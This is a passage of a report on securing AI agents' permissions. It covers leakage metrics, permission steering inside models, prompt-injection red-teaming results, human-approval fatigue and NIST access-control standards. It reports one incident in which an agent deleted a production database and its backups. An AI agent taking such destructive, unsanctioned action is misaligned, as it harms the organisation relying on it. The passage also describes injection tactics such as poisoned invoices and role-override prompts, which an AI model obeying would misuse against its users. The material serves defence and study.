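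$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{total weight of unneeded calls the defence allows}}{\text{total weight of unneeded calls offered}}$$

An unneeded call that only reads the user's own data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that affects money or other people has a weight of 27. Sharma and colleagues applied these weights to five defences, including Progent, AC4A and auto mode, on 97 tasks. Two defences with almost the same leakage differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed, so tight limits don't have to make an agent useless. The leakage also changed when a different model made the decisions, and even when Sharma and colleagues repeated the same questions, so a company can't assume from one test that a model-based defence will give the same answers later.

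### Permissions inside the model

Access control normally determines which records a model can read. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to control what the model reveals after reading them. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues gave two small models the same questions with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and compared the hidden states. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

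PERMIT uses this pattern to adjust the hidden state $h$ while the model writes. In the better of its two versions, the adjustment for permission level $k$ is

$$h' = h+\alpha R^{\top}(W_k z+b_k-z),\qquad z=Rh$$

The matrix $R$ picks out the directions related to permissions, and $z$ is the position of the hidden state along them. Training on example answers sets $R$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ and leaves the original model unchanged. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The model leaks data if $\alpha$ is too low and withholds facts the user is allowed to see if it is too high.

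Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on medical-system records with four staff roles, each with four permission levels. The table shows how often answers revealed restricted data and a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately they gave the permitted facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
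| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When attackers told Llama to ignore the rules or to pretend that the user was an administrator, it leaked in 14.0% of cases with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT. These were simple attacks, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They see PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control, which must supply the user's permission level. If a user should never see a record, it is safer to keep that record out of the model's context. PERMIT is more useful when the model needs a whole record to answer but may reveal only part of it.

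### Injection tests with attackers who adapt

All these methods depend on models that an attacker may try to mislead, and the attacker's success can depend heavily on effort. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted known injections unusually well. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time in simulated office tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

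Repeated attempts also helped attackers, raising the average success rate across five harmful goals from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The rate reached only 80%, so some goals probably stayed hard to reach however often CAISI tried.

That model is two years old, and later models resist attacks better. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least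 once, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation before attacking, which real attackers usually can't, so the rates may overstate the everyday risk.

Newer results come from July 2026, when Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in a test that Anthropic commissioned.

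| Models and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

For the Claude models, nearly all the protection came from the models themselves, while automatic review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against the models being tested, the step that raised CAISI's figure from 11% to 81%. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its review feature. The zero result is good evidence that the newest models resist attacks made for their predecessors, but much weaker evidence that they resist an attacker who studies the current model. Gray Swan has kept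 running its competition to test models against that kind of attacker, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What a person can add

Daniel, the supervisor, may know things that the company's systems haven't recorded. Perhaps he met the supplier's new finance director last week, or heard that its factory had closed. He can also phone the supplier. If he approves a fraudulent payment, the company can ask him to explain himself and take away his authority, so he, unlike a classifier, has a reason to be careful.

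NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue, though it accepts that accountability makes such approval tempting. Attackers already exploit this fatigue at login by sending someone so many requests to confirm a sign-in that the person finally accepts one. NIST expects that people will learn to click "allow" by reflex if agents ask too often. Such an approval is poor evidence that the person meant to authorize anything, so fatigue also weakens the accountability argument.

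### How people respond to approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

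Adding human review helped little in this study. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. However, they weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than Daniel would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated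 approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Better prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each use one of four prompt designs to review agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
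|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from arranging that information around the consequence is uncertain because the interval for the difference includes zero. Even with the best design, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and the session lasted only about 20 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up.

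### Plans, standing rules and risk levels

An agent can ask for approval less often if the user approves a plan before it starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a solution AI companies are working on. Maria might see that the plan includes preparing 14 payments and changing one bank account, and ask about the change. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to object to. A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the agent should ask Maria before taking any new kind of action.

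Users could also set standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those 7, compared with about 40% for people who set rules in advance. The rules decided little in advance because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask me". They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

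In the remaining design, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all 7 excessive actions, and users approved 46% of them. A good classifier can therefore refer the right actions and still achieve little if the user approves them.

The company could instead ask Daniel only above a certain level of risk, as with the expected-loss thresholds for payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so a shorter queue won't be enough by itself. Daniel also needs to see the new account number next to the old one and have time to phone.

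### Judgement that narrows and judgement that widens

How much harm a mistaken judgement can do depends on how the company connects it to the fixed rules. Let $B$ be the set of calls that the fixed rules permit, and $J$ the set that the judge approves. The company can require both approvals or accept either one:

$$\text{narrowing: } B\cap J\qquad\qquad \text{widening: } B\cup J$$

Under narrowing, a call outside $B$ fails whatever the judge decides. A harmful call inside $B$, which would have gone through without the judge, succeeds only if the judge misses it. Even a judge that misses 17% of harmful calls is therefore an improvement, as long as the company doesn't relax its fixed rules because it is relying on the judge.

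If a model can widen an agent's permissions beyond its role, attackers can gain access by deceiving the model. For example, an invoice agent's role might not let it edit bank details, but a model may grant that permission if a supplier's letter looks genuine. Attackers then have a reason to forge letters that would have achieved nothing under the role alone. Even if the model rarely accepts a forgery, they can keep sending letters until one works.

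*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a design in which a model writes a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each task. The lease can only narrow the user's existing authority, and fixed code validates it before any action takes effect. Progent's solver serves a similar purpose by sending every policy expansion for approval.

A judge can also narrow or widen access depending on what it replaces. Auto mode adds a restriction for a developer who had turned off all permission prompts. But if the developer had been reading every prompt carefully, auto mode gives some of those decisions to a less reliable judge, which Anthropic calls "arguably a regression".

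Somebody has to be able to widen an agent's permissions, or its role could never change. That person should make the change outside the agent's task, using information from a source the agent can't influence. If Daniel grants a permission by clicking a button in the middle of the agent's work, he is relying on the agent's explanation of why it needs that permission. The agent wouldn't need extra permission if Maria confirmed a supplier's new account by phone and entered it herself.

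Narrowing what gets approved also causes wrong refusals. When Jing and colleagues added a second reviewing model after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to agree, the second model removed the one wrong approval but refused 171 more lawful requests, out of 767. Jing and colleagues warn that people who meet repeated refusals may switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions. A judge that is too strict can therefore end up widening the agent's access.

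## What NIST's general security standards require

US federal agencies that deploy AI agents already have to follow security standards that NIST wrote for employees and conventional software. The main one is Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It requires agencies to enforce an access policy but leaves most of that policy to them, including the choice between fixed roles and risk-based decisions.

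### How SP 800-53 works

SP 800-53 groups safeguards, called controls, into 20 families. The most important families for agents are access control (AC), identification and authentication (IA), and audit and accountability (AU). A base control such as AC-2 can have enhancements, numbered AC-2(1), AC-2(2) and so on, which add to it or make it stricter.

No agency has to implement the whole catalogue. It selects controls for a system in these steps:

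1. It rates the harm that would follow if the system's information leaked, became wrong or became unavailable. Each of the three ratings is low, moderate or high.
2. It gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. This scheme comes from two mandatory standards, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200.
3. It takes the baseline for that rating, a ready-made list of controls in a companion document, SP 800-53B.
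4. It tailors the baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in blanks in their wording.
5. A senior official accepts the resulting plan, and with it the remaining risk.

For the system that includes the invoice agent, a false payment or a leaked contract could do serious damage, but a day without the system would only mean more work for Maria. The rating is therefore

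$$\max(\text{moderate},\ \text{moderate},\ \text{low})=\text{moderate}$$

Tailoring can make a baseline stricter. For example, the U.S. Department of Education added separation of duties and least privilege to its baseline for low-impact systems in 2022, according to its access-control standard (2025).

The blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, leave agencies a lot of freedom. AC-2(6), on dynamic privileges, consists of the word "implement" followed by a blank for the capabilities the agency chooses. Once an agency fills in a blank, its answer becomes part of the control, and assessors check the system against it.

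The SP 800-53 controls are mandatory for federal information systems, including those a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. They could therefore apply to the company with the invoice agent if it paid an agency's suppliers under contract. Otherwise, they are voluntary for the company.

NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated in July 2026, lists release 5.2.0 from August 2025 as the newest version of SP 800-53. That release mainly dealt with software updates and patches, and it did not change the baselines or the wording of the controls discussed here.

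### Which controls the baselines select

| Control | What it requires, in brief | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve, monitor, review and remove accounts | Low, moderate, high |
| AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management | Change privileges while the system runs | None |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the approved access policy | Low, moderate, high |
| AC-3(7), role-based access control | Base access on roles | None |
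| AC-3(13), attribute-based access control | Base access on attributes | None |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Control where information may travel | Moderate, high |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide conflicting duties | Moderate, high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Moderate, high |
| AC-24, access control decisions | Decide on each request before enforcement | None |
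| AC-25, reference monitor | Enforce policy with a tamper-proof, testable mechanism | None |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Identify services and applications before they communicate | None |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep proof of who performed chosen actions | High |

Half of these controls are in no baseline. An agency can add any of them by tailoring, but it can meet the baseline without them. Role-based and attribute-based access control are both optional, so an agency can comply with AC-3 by using either model or by keeping a list of permitted users for each resource.

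### Accounts and identity

Under AC-2, the company would have to decide what kind of account the agent gets, name a manager for the account, approve its privileges and review them on a schedule. The agent would probably get a service account, which is one of the types NIST lists. NIST includes shared accounts among the types an organisation may want to prohibit, because they make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

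AC-2 requires someone to notify the account manager when an employee leaves or changes jobs. An agent's work can change just as much when a developer replaces its model or connects a new tool. AC-2 doesn't mention those events, but the company should treat them as job changes and review the account each time.

The baselines are weaker on the agent's own identity. IA-2, which is in all three, requires a system to identify each employee and link that identity to any process acting for them. An agent working for Maria must therefore be linked to Maria's identity. IA-9 would also require the agent to identify itself as a separate application, but no baseline includes it. A log that showed only Maria's name might satisfy the baseline, but an auditor could not tell from it whether she or the agent had prepared a payment.

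AU-10 applies to actions by an individual or by a "process acting on behalf of an individual", so its wording already includes agents. For the invoice agent, the company could sign each log entry with a key the agent can't read. The signature would prove that a request with the agent's credentials reached the gateway while the agent was working for Maria. It wouldn't prove that Maria wanted the payment, because the company would sign the log entry for a request caused by a poisoned invoice in the same way.

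### Enforcement outside the model

AC-3 applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, so it covers the agent. It doesn't specify where enforcement must happen. A company would struggle to defend a claim that a line in the system prompt enforces its payment policy, because assessors look for evidence that a control works as intended, and Uppala's tests showed that models don't always obey such a line.

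Two of the optional controls describe the design favored by supporters of checks outside the model. AC-24 covers the decision on each request, and NIST's notes on it explain that one component can make the decision and another can enforce it, as with the policy decision point and the payment gateway. AC-25 restates Anderson's reference monitor and leaves a blank for the policies the monitor must enforce, so the company could apply it to payments alone, without verifying every tool to that standard. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a page on a reference site for NIST's controls, shows that AC-25 is in none of the three baselines.

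NIST also has an optional control, AC-3(2), that requires two authorized individuals to approve certain commands. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. On a literal reading, an agent can't be one of the two. AC-5 is looser, because NIST's explanation allows duties to be split between "different individuals or roles". Two agents with different roles might meet that wording even if both ran on the same model.

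### Least privilege and information flow

AC-6 limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. In a draft outline for planned guidance on AI systems, NIST (2026) explicitly applies this principle to AI agents and expects their permissions to change over a system's life. But the invoice agent's needs change from one invoice to the next, so the company could comply with AC-6 and still give the agent a role that is too broad for most invoices.

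AC-6 is also missing from the low baseline. An agency that rates its system as low impact must enforce its access policy, but no control in that baseline requires the policy to be narrow. The rating should therefore take the agent's tools into account. A system that holds only public information might still need a higher rating if its agent can send email in the agency's name.

AC-4 covers where information may go, regardless of who has access to it. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to read the accounts mailbox and email suppliers, but not to send one supplier's prices to another. One enhancement, AC-4(1), compares a label on the information with a label on its destination. In NIST's example, a file marked "Top Secret" can't move to a place marked "Secret".

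Labels work best when information stays in separate files. An agent puts invoices, supplier records and Maria's instructions into one context, and the model may combine them in a single sentence. AC-4 doesn't provide a way to label that sentence. NIST accepts that software can't decide every case, and AC-4(9) lets an organisation require human review of chosen flows. NIST also warns that ordinary commercial software doesn't offer most of the advanced AC-4 enhancements, which need specialised products.

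### SP 800-162 on attributes

NIST's 2014 *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (SP 800-162) explains the model behind AC-3(13). Under its definition, the requester can be a person or a "non-person entity" such as a device or program, so the definition already covers agents.

The guide treats RBAC as a special case of ABAC in which the policy uses a single attribute, the requester's role. It also notes that attribute rules can admit users who were unknown when the rules were written. This would help a company that starts many short-lived agents, because each agent could get access based on its attributes without an administrator assigning it permissions individually.

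Besides the components that make and enforce access decisions, the guide describes a policy information point, which fetches the attributes, and a policy administration point, where administrators manage the rules. Much of its advice is about keeping attributes accurate and up to date. For example, a policy information point might store copies of supplier records and refresh them every hour. If someone changes a supplier's bank account at 9:05, a payment at 9:20 could wrongly pass the 30-day rule because the stored copy still has the old date.

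The guide's examples of environmental conditions include the time of day and the current threat level. During a wave of invoice fraud, the company could raise the threat level and have its rule block payments to new accounts. Access can then change with the threat without a risk score, because a person or another system sets the level and the rule only checks it.

### SP 800-207 and its trust algorithms

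SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), rejects the assumption, common in older networks, that any request from inside the organisation can be trusted. The organisation should authenticate and authorize each requester before granting access to a resource, grant only the privileges the task needs, and keep reassessing that trust during the session. This suits agents, because an injected request comes from inside the network with valid credentials. The timing of the checks matters because if the company assesses the agent at 9:00 and the agent reads a poisoned invoice at 9:20, the first assessment is out of date by the time the agent proposes a payment.

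SP 800-207 calls the decision procedure a trust algorithm and describes two main kinds. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for that resource. A score-based algorithm calculates a level of confidence from several sources of data, using weights the organisation chooses, and compares it with a threshold for the resource. In simplified form, with conditions $c_1$ to $c_n$, data values $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and threshold $\theta$, the two rules are

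$$\text{criteria: } c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_n \qquad\qquad \text{score: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i>\theta$$

The two can give opposite answers to the same request. Suppose the company scores each payment from 0 to 1 on three factors: the agent's credential (weight 0.4), how normal its behaviour is (0.3) and how long the supplier has had its present bank account (0.3). The threshold is 0.6. A hijacked agent proposes a payment to an account that someone changed yesterday. The credential is perfect, the behaviour scores 0.9 and the age of the account scores 0, so the total is

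$$0.4\times 1+0.3\times 0.9+0.3\times 0=0.67$$

The payment passes because two good values make up for the bad one. It would fail under a criteria-based algorithm with the 30-day rule as a condition. A higher threshold would fix this case, but the company would have to test it against every other combination of values. It is safer to keep the 30-day rule as a condition that no score can override, and to use the score only to stop further payments.

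SP 800-207 also distinguishes algorithms by whether they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, and NIST warns that it can miss an attacker who stays within a user's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent behaviour. In NIST's example, an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day triggers an alert by requesting more than 100. NIST considers contextual algorithms better where an organisation can run them. It expects contextual algorithms that also use scores to adapt faster than rules that administrators change by hand.

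The human resources example needs adjusting for agents, because an agent might legitimately open 100 records in a minute at the end of a quarter. The company would have to compare the agent's activity with its past runs on similar work, as RATION does, rather than with an employee's daily activity.

SP 800-207 briefly discusses AI agents in a passage on software that helps administer security. NIST warned in 2020 that an attacker who could interact with such an agent might trick it into doing something the attacker was not authorized to do, and it treated how these agents should authenticate as unsettled. The warning is similar to today's concern about prompt injection, but the passage set no requirement to prevent such attacks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists SP 800-207 as a possible reference point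 for work on agents.

### No requirement for RAdAC

None of these documents requires risk-adaptive access control (RAdAC). The base controls in SP 800-53 on accounts, enforcement and information flow don't mention it, and no baseline requires an agency to calculate the risk of a request. SP 800-207 presents score-based algorithms as one option, but the score measures confidence in the request and, unlike RAdAC, doesn't weigh that against operational need.

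An agency that wanted RAdAC could still build much of it from optional controls:

- AC-2(6) covers privileges that change with the organisation's operational needs or in an emergency.
- AC-4(3) allows the rules on information flow to change with the threat, the urgency of the work or the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- AC-3(10) allows chosen people to override an automatic refusal under chosen conditions, such as a threat to life, and requires a record of each override.

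Supporters of fixed rules can point to AC-3(7) on roles and to criteria-based algorithms, both of which are just as optional. NIST acknowledges the main weakness of such rules in its notes on AC-3(7), which say that roles simplify administration but can increase risk if they give people more access than they need.

NIST often describes its whole approach as risk-based, but in SP 800-53 the term mainly refers to how an organisation selects controls for a system before anyone uses it. An agency can assess its risks thoroughly, choose fixed roles as a result, and never assess the risk of an individual request.

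### How well the controls fit agents

The controls on enforcement apply to agents almost unchanged, because conventional software still checks the requests. A gateway can apply AC-3, AC-24 and AC-25 in the same way whether a person or a model proposed the payment. Controls on the requester fit agents less well, and some are written as if the requester were a person. For example, AC-2(12) requires monitoring accounts for unusual use, and NIST's examples are odd hours and unfamiliar locations, which are poor signals for an agent.

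Other controls are designed for programs whose needs are known in advance. AC-3(12), which is optional, requires applications to declare during installation which system functions they need, and requires approval for later changes. That works for a phone app that needs the camera. An agent's developer can also declare its tools, but the declaration won't show which suppliers' records the agent will need on a given day or what it will do with them.

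The largest gap is in the blanks that the standards leave organisations to fill in. Koch (2026) similarly argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that an organisation can satisfy ISO standards or NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework while its agent has no meaningful limits when it runs. Koch proposes rewriting each requirement as a list of seven items: who acts, the type of action, the resource it affects, the conditions, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. If the organisation can't state the conditions precisely, it probably shouldn't automate the decision.

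In his example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" converts easily into a check before each order. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to design, audits and human review. His method is untested, but it would help an agency turn SP 800-53 into rules for a gateway. The invoice company might fill in the blanks like this:

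| Control | What the organisation has to specify | A possible answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2(13) | How quickly to disable a high-risk user's account | Within seconds, by automatic means |
| AC-3(2) | Actions that need two people | Changing a supplier's bank account |
| AC-3(8) | When a withdrawn permission stops working | At the next tool call |
| AC-4 | Rules on where information may go | One supplier's data never goes to another |
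| AC-5 | Duties to separate | Preparing and releasing payments |
| AU-10 | Actions that need proof | Payment releases and bank changes |

Another company could fill in the same blanks with looser values and still comply. AC-2(13) covers people who intend harm or "through whom adversaries will cause harm", and the second description also fits a hijacked agent. An organisation might reasonably allow an hour to disable an employee's account. If it also allowed an hour for an agent that makes one call a second, the agent could make 3,600 calls before it lost access.

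## What NIST has said about AI agents since 2025

Since August 2025, NIST has been working on guidance specifically for AI agents, mainly through two projects. One would select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for AI systems. The other, on agents' identity and authorization, belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems with commercial products. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also published practices for handling incidents with agents.

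None of this work has yet produced a requirement, though readers can easily think it has. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues has mostly questions on access, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes it as "detailing best practices for governing agents".

| Document or plan | Date | Status | What it offers on access |
|---|---|---|---|
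| Concept paper on control overlays | August 2025 | Proposal | A plan to adapt SP 800-53 controls to agents |
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Questions to the public | Nothing to follow yet |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorization | February 2026 | Draft proposal | Questions and a list of candidate standards |
| *Back to the Future* | August 2026 | Blog post | Warnings about five common practices |
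| Software-development demonstration | September 2026 | Planned work | An example for others to study |
| Incident practices | October 2026 | Voluntary practices | Least privilege and network limits during training and testing |
| Design tenets | October 2026 | Blog post | Ten principles for agent identity systems |

### Control overlays for agents

A control overlay is a selection of NIST security controls adapted to one kind of system, which an agency uses when tailoring its baseline. The overlay can add controls to the baseline, drop others, and suggest values for the blanks in controls. For the invoice agent, an overlay could add the controls on service identity (IA-9) and the reference monitor (AC-25), which no baseline includes. It could also recommend disabling a hijacked agent within seconds.

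NIST proposed the overlays in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and security controls for AI developers. NIST plans to publish the overlays as the Internal Report series IR 8605, with volume D covering both single and multiple agents.

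NIST has not published a draft overlay for agents. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, such as one that estimates whether an invoice is fraudulent. In early December 2026, more than 15 months after the concept paper, NIST still listed the two agent overlays as proposals, so it is unknown which controls it will choose for agents or how strict its suggested values will be.

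Even a finished overlay may not bind anyone at first, because agencies must follow Internal Reports only when OMB tells them to. It could still have a large effect if agencies write its values into their own security plans.

NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 because of the White House order on "super intelligence".

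### Questions about identity and authorization

NIST classes the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues as an initial public draft. Booth and colleagues raise the question of how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are unpredictable, but they don't answer it. Supporters of fixed roles and supporters of risk-based control disagree on this question.

Booth and colleagues also ask whether authorization policies can change while an agent is running, particularly when the agent gains access to new tools and combines data from several sources. For example, Maria is allowed to read any single invoice. If the agent compiles a table of what every supplier charges, the table could be far more sensitive than the invoices, and the permissions on the individual files would not determine whether she is allowed to see it.

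The proposed project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, to help assess the risk of its actions. The payment gateway could then treat a proposal differently if the agent had read an email from a stranger just before making it.

The paper lists existing standards that the project might use:

- OAuth lets a person or organisation give software a token, a digital pass with limited permissions, so that the software doesn't need a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already relies on it.
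- OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to establish who a user is.
- SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, which they can prove to one another.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems. It could help a company remove a retired agent everywhere at once.
- Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a form of attribute-based access control whose policies can change in response to events.

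Booth and colleagues limit the project's initial scope to agents that an organisation runs itself, where it can see and control what they connect to, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. The project would therefore cover the company's invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that writes to it.

NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work and co-wrote the concept paper, said respondents disagreed over whether to extend or replace existing standards, and more favoured extending them.

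Several identity vendors took part in the discussion. SpruceID proposed giving each agent a lasting identity but short-lived permissions limited to the task. 1Password wants authorization that adapts in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. The two ideas are compatible, but 1Password's needs someone to decide which changes in behaviour should matter, which is the hard part of risk-adaptive control.

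The NCCoE has since widened its plans to include consumer uses, such as agents that shop for people. In September 2026, it outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. Software development will be a demanding test because coding agents often need a shell, which makes it easy to get around limits on their other tools.

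### Five outdated practices

NIST published *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, on 27 August 2026. It draws on the comments about the concept paper and on talks with companies, and argues that early users of agents are repeating decades-old security mistakes. One of the five mistakes is relying too heavily on human approval, and the others concern credentials and access.

People often give an agent their own password, so an auditor can't tell the agent's actions from theirs. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but a public website may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that signs in with the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

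Developers also give agents keys that stay valid for months or years. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, permit few actions and work with only one service. It also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires the sender to prove it holds a separate private key, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key. NIST IR 8587 gives more advice on protecting tokens.

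These measures protect much less against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still holds its own token and private key. But a token that permits few actions limits the damage, whether the attacker has stolen it or is influencing the agent that holds it.

The third practice is giving agents too much access. NIST names "broad, role-based entitlements" as a lasting problem, even in organisations that have moved to modern systems. A narrow role like "invoice assistant" would largely avoid this problem. IT Brew reports that in May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a software company that serves car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

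NIST points to two standards that could help. With Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, a token can describe one particular action. The invoice agent could get a token to prepare a payment of up to $4,000 against one order, instead of a token that covers payments in general. AuthZEN defines a common way for tools to request decisions from a separate policy decision point, so the payment system and the mail system could use the same policy even if different vendors made them.

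NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials that are no longer in use, such as those of a former employee. A company therefore has to search for old credentials as well as limit the new ones it issues.

The last practice is running an agent on a person's own computer under that person's account. The agent can open every file the person can, and other systems may attribute its actions to that person. NIST accepts that people will keep doing this because it is convenient, and suggests running the agent in a container, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach.

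A newer danger in MCP comes from elicitation, a feature that lets the agent's tools request more information from the user during a task. The invoice agent might need this to find out which of two orders a supplier means. But a tool could also use it to request Maria's password, which would bring back credential sharing. The MCP specification warns developers not to request sensitive information through elicitation.

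### The ten design tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published a second post in the series, which sets out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. Booth, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) groups the tenets by theme and does not list them one by one. In its account, they cover these points:

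- Each agent has an identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and someone can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A record that the agent can't alter, and that would reveal tampering, covers its actions.

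The post is more definite than the concept paper. In February, NIST asked how to establish least privilege. By October, it was telling designers to keep access minimal and make access decisions deterministic. It also said of the model's own safeguards that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST has so far published the tenets only in a blog post, and according to Biometric Update, it accepts that today's standards and products don't fully meet all of them. The tenets will guide the NCCoE's demonstrations, which should lead to a practice guide in the SP 1800 series. A company could already use the tenets as questions for vendors, though some vendors may not yet have good answers.

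### Deterministic decisions and the confused deputy

NIST intends the tenets to work in combination. The example that Biometric Update reports is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The poisoned invoice is an attack of this kind, because the attacker can't edit supplier records but hopes that the agent can. NIST's defence combines four tenets, which might apply to the company like this:

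| Tenet | How the company could apply it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
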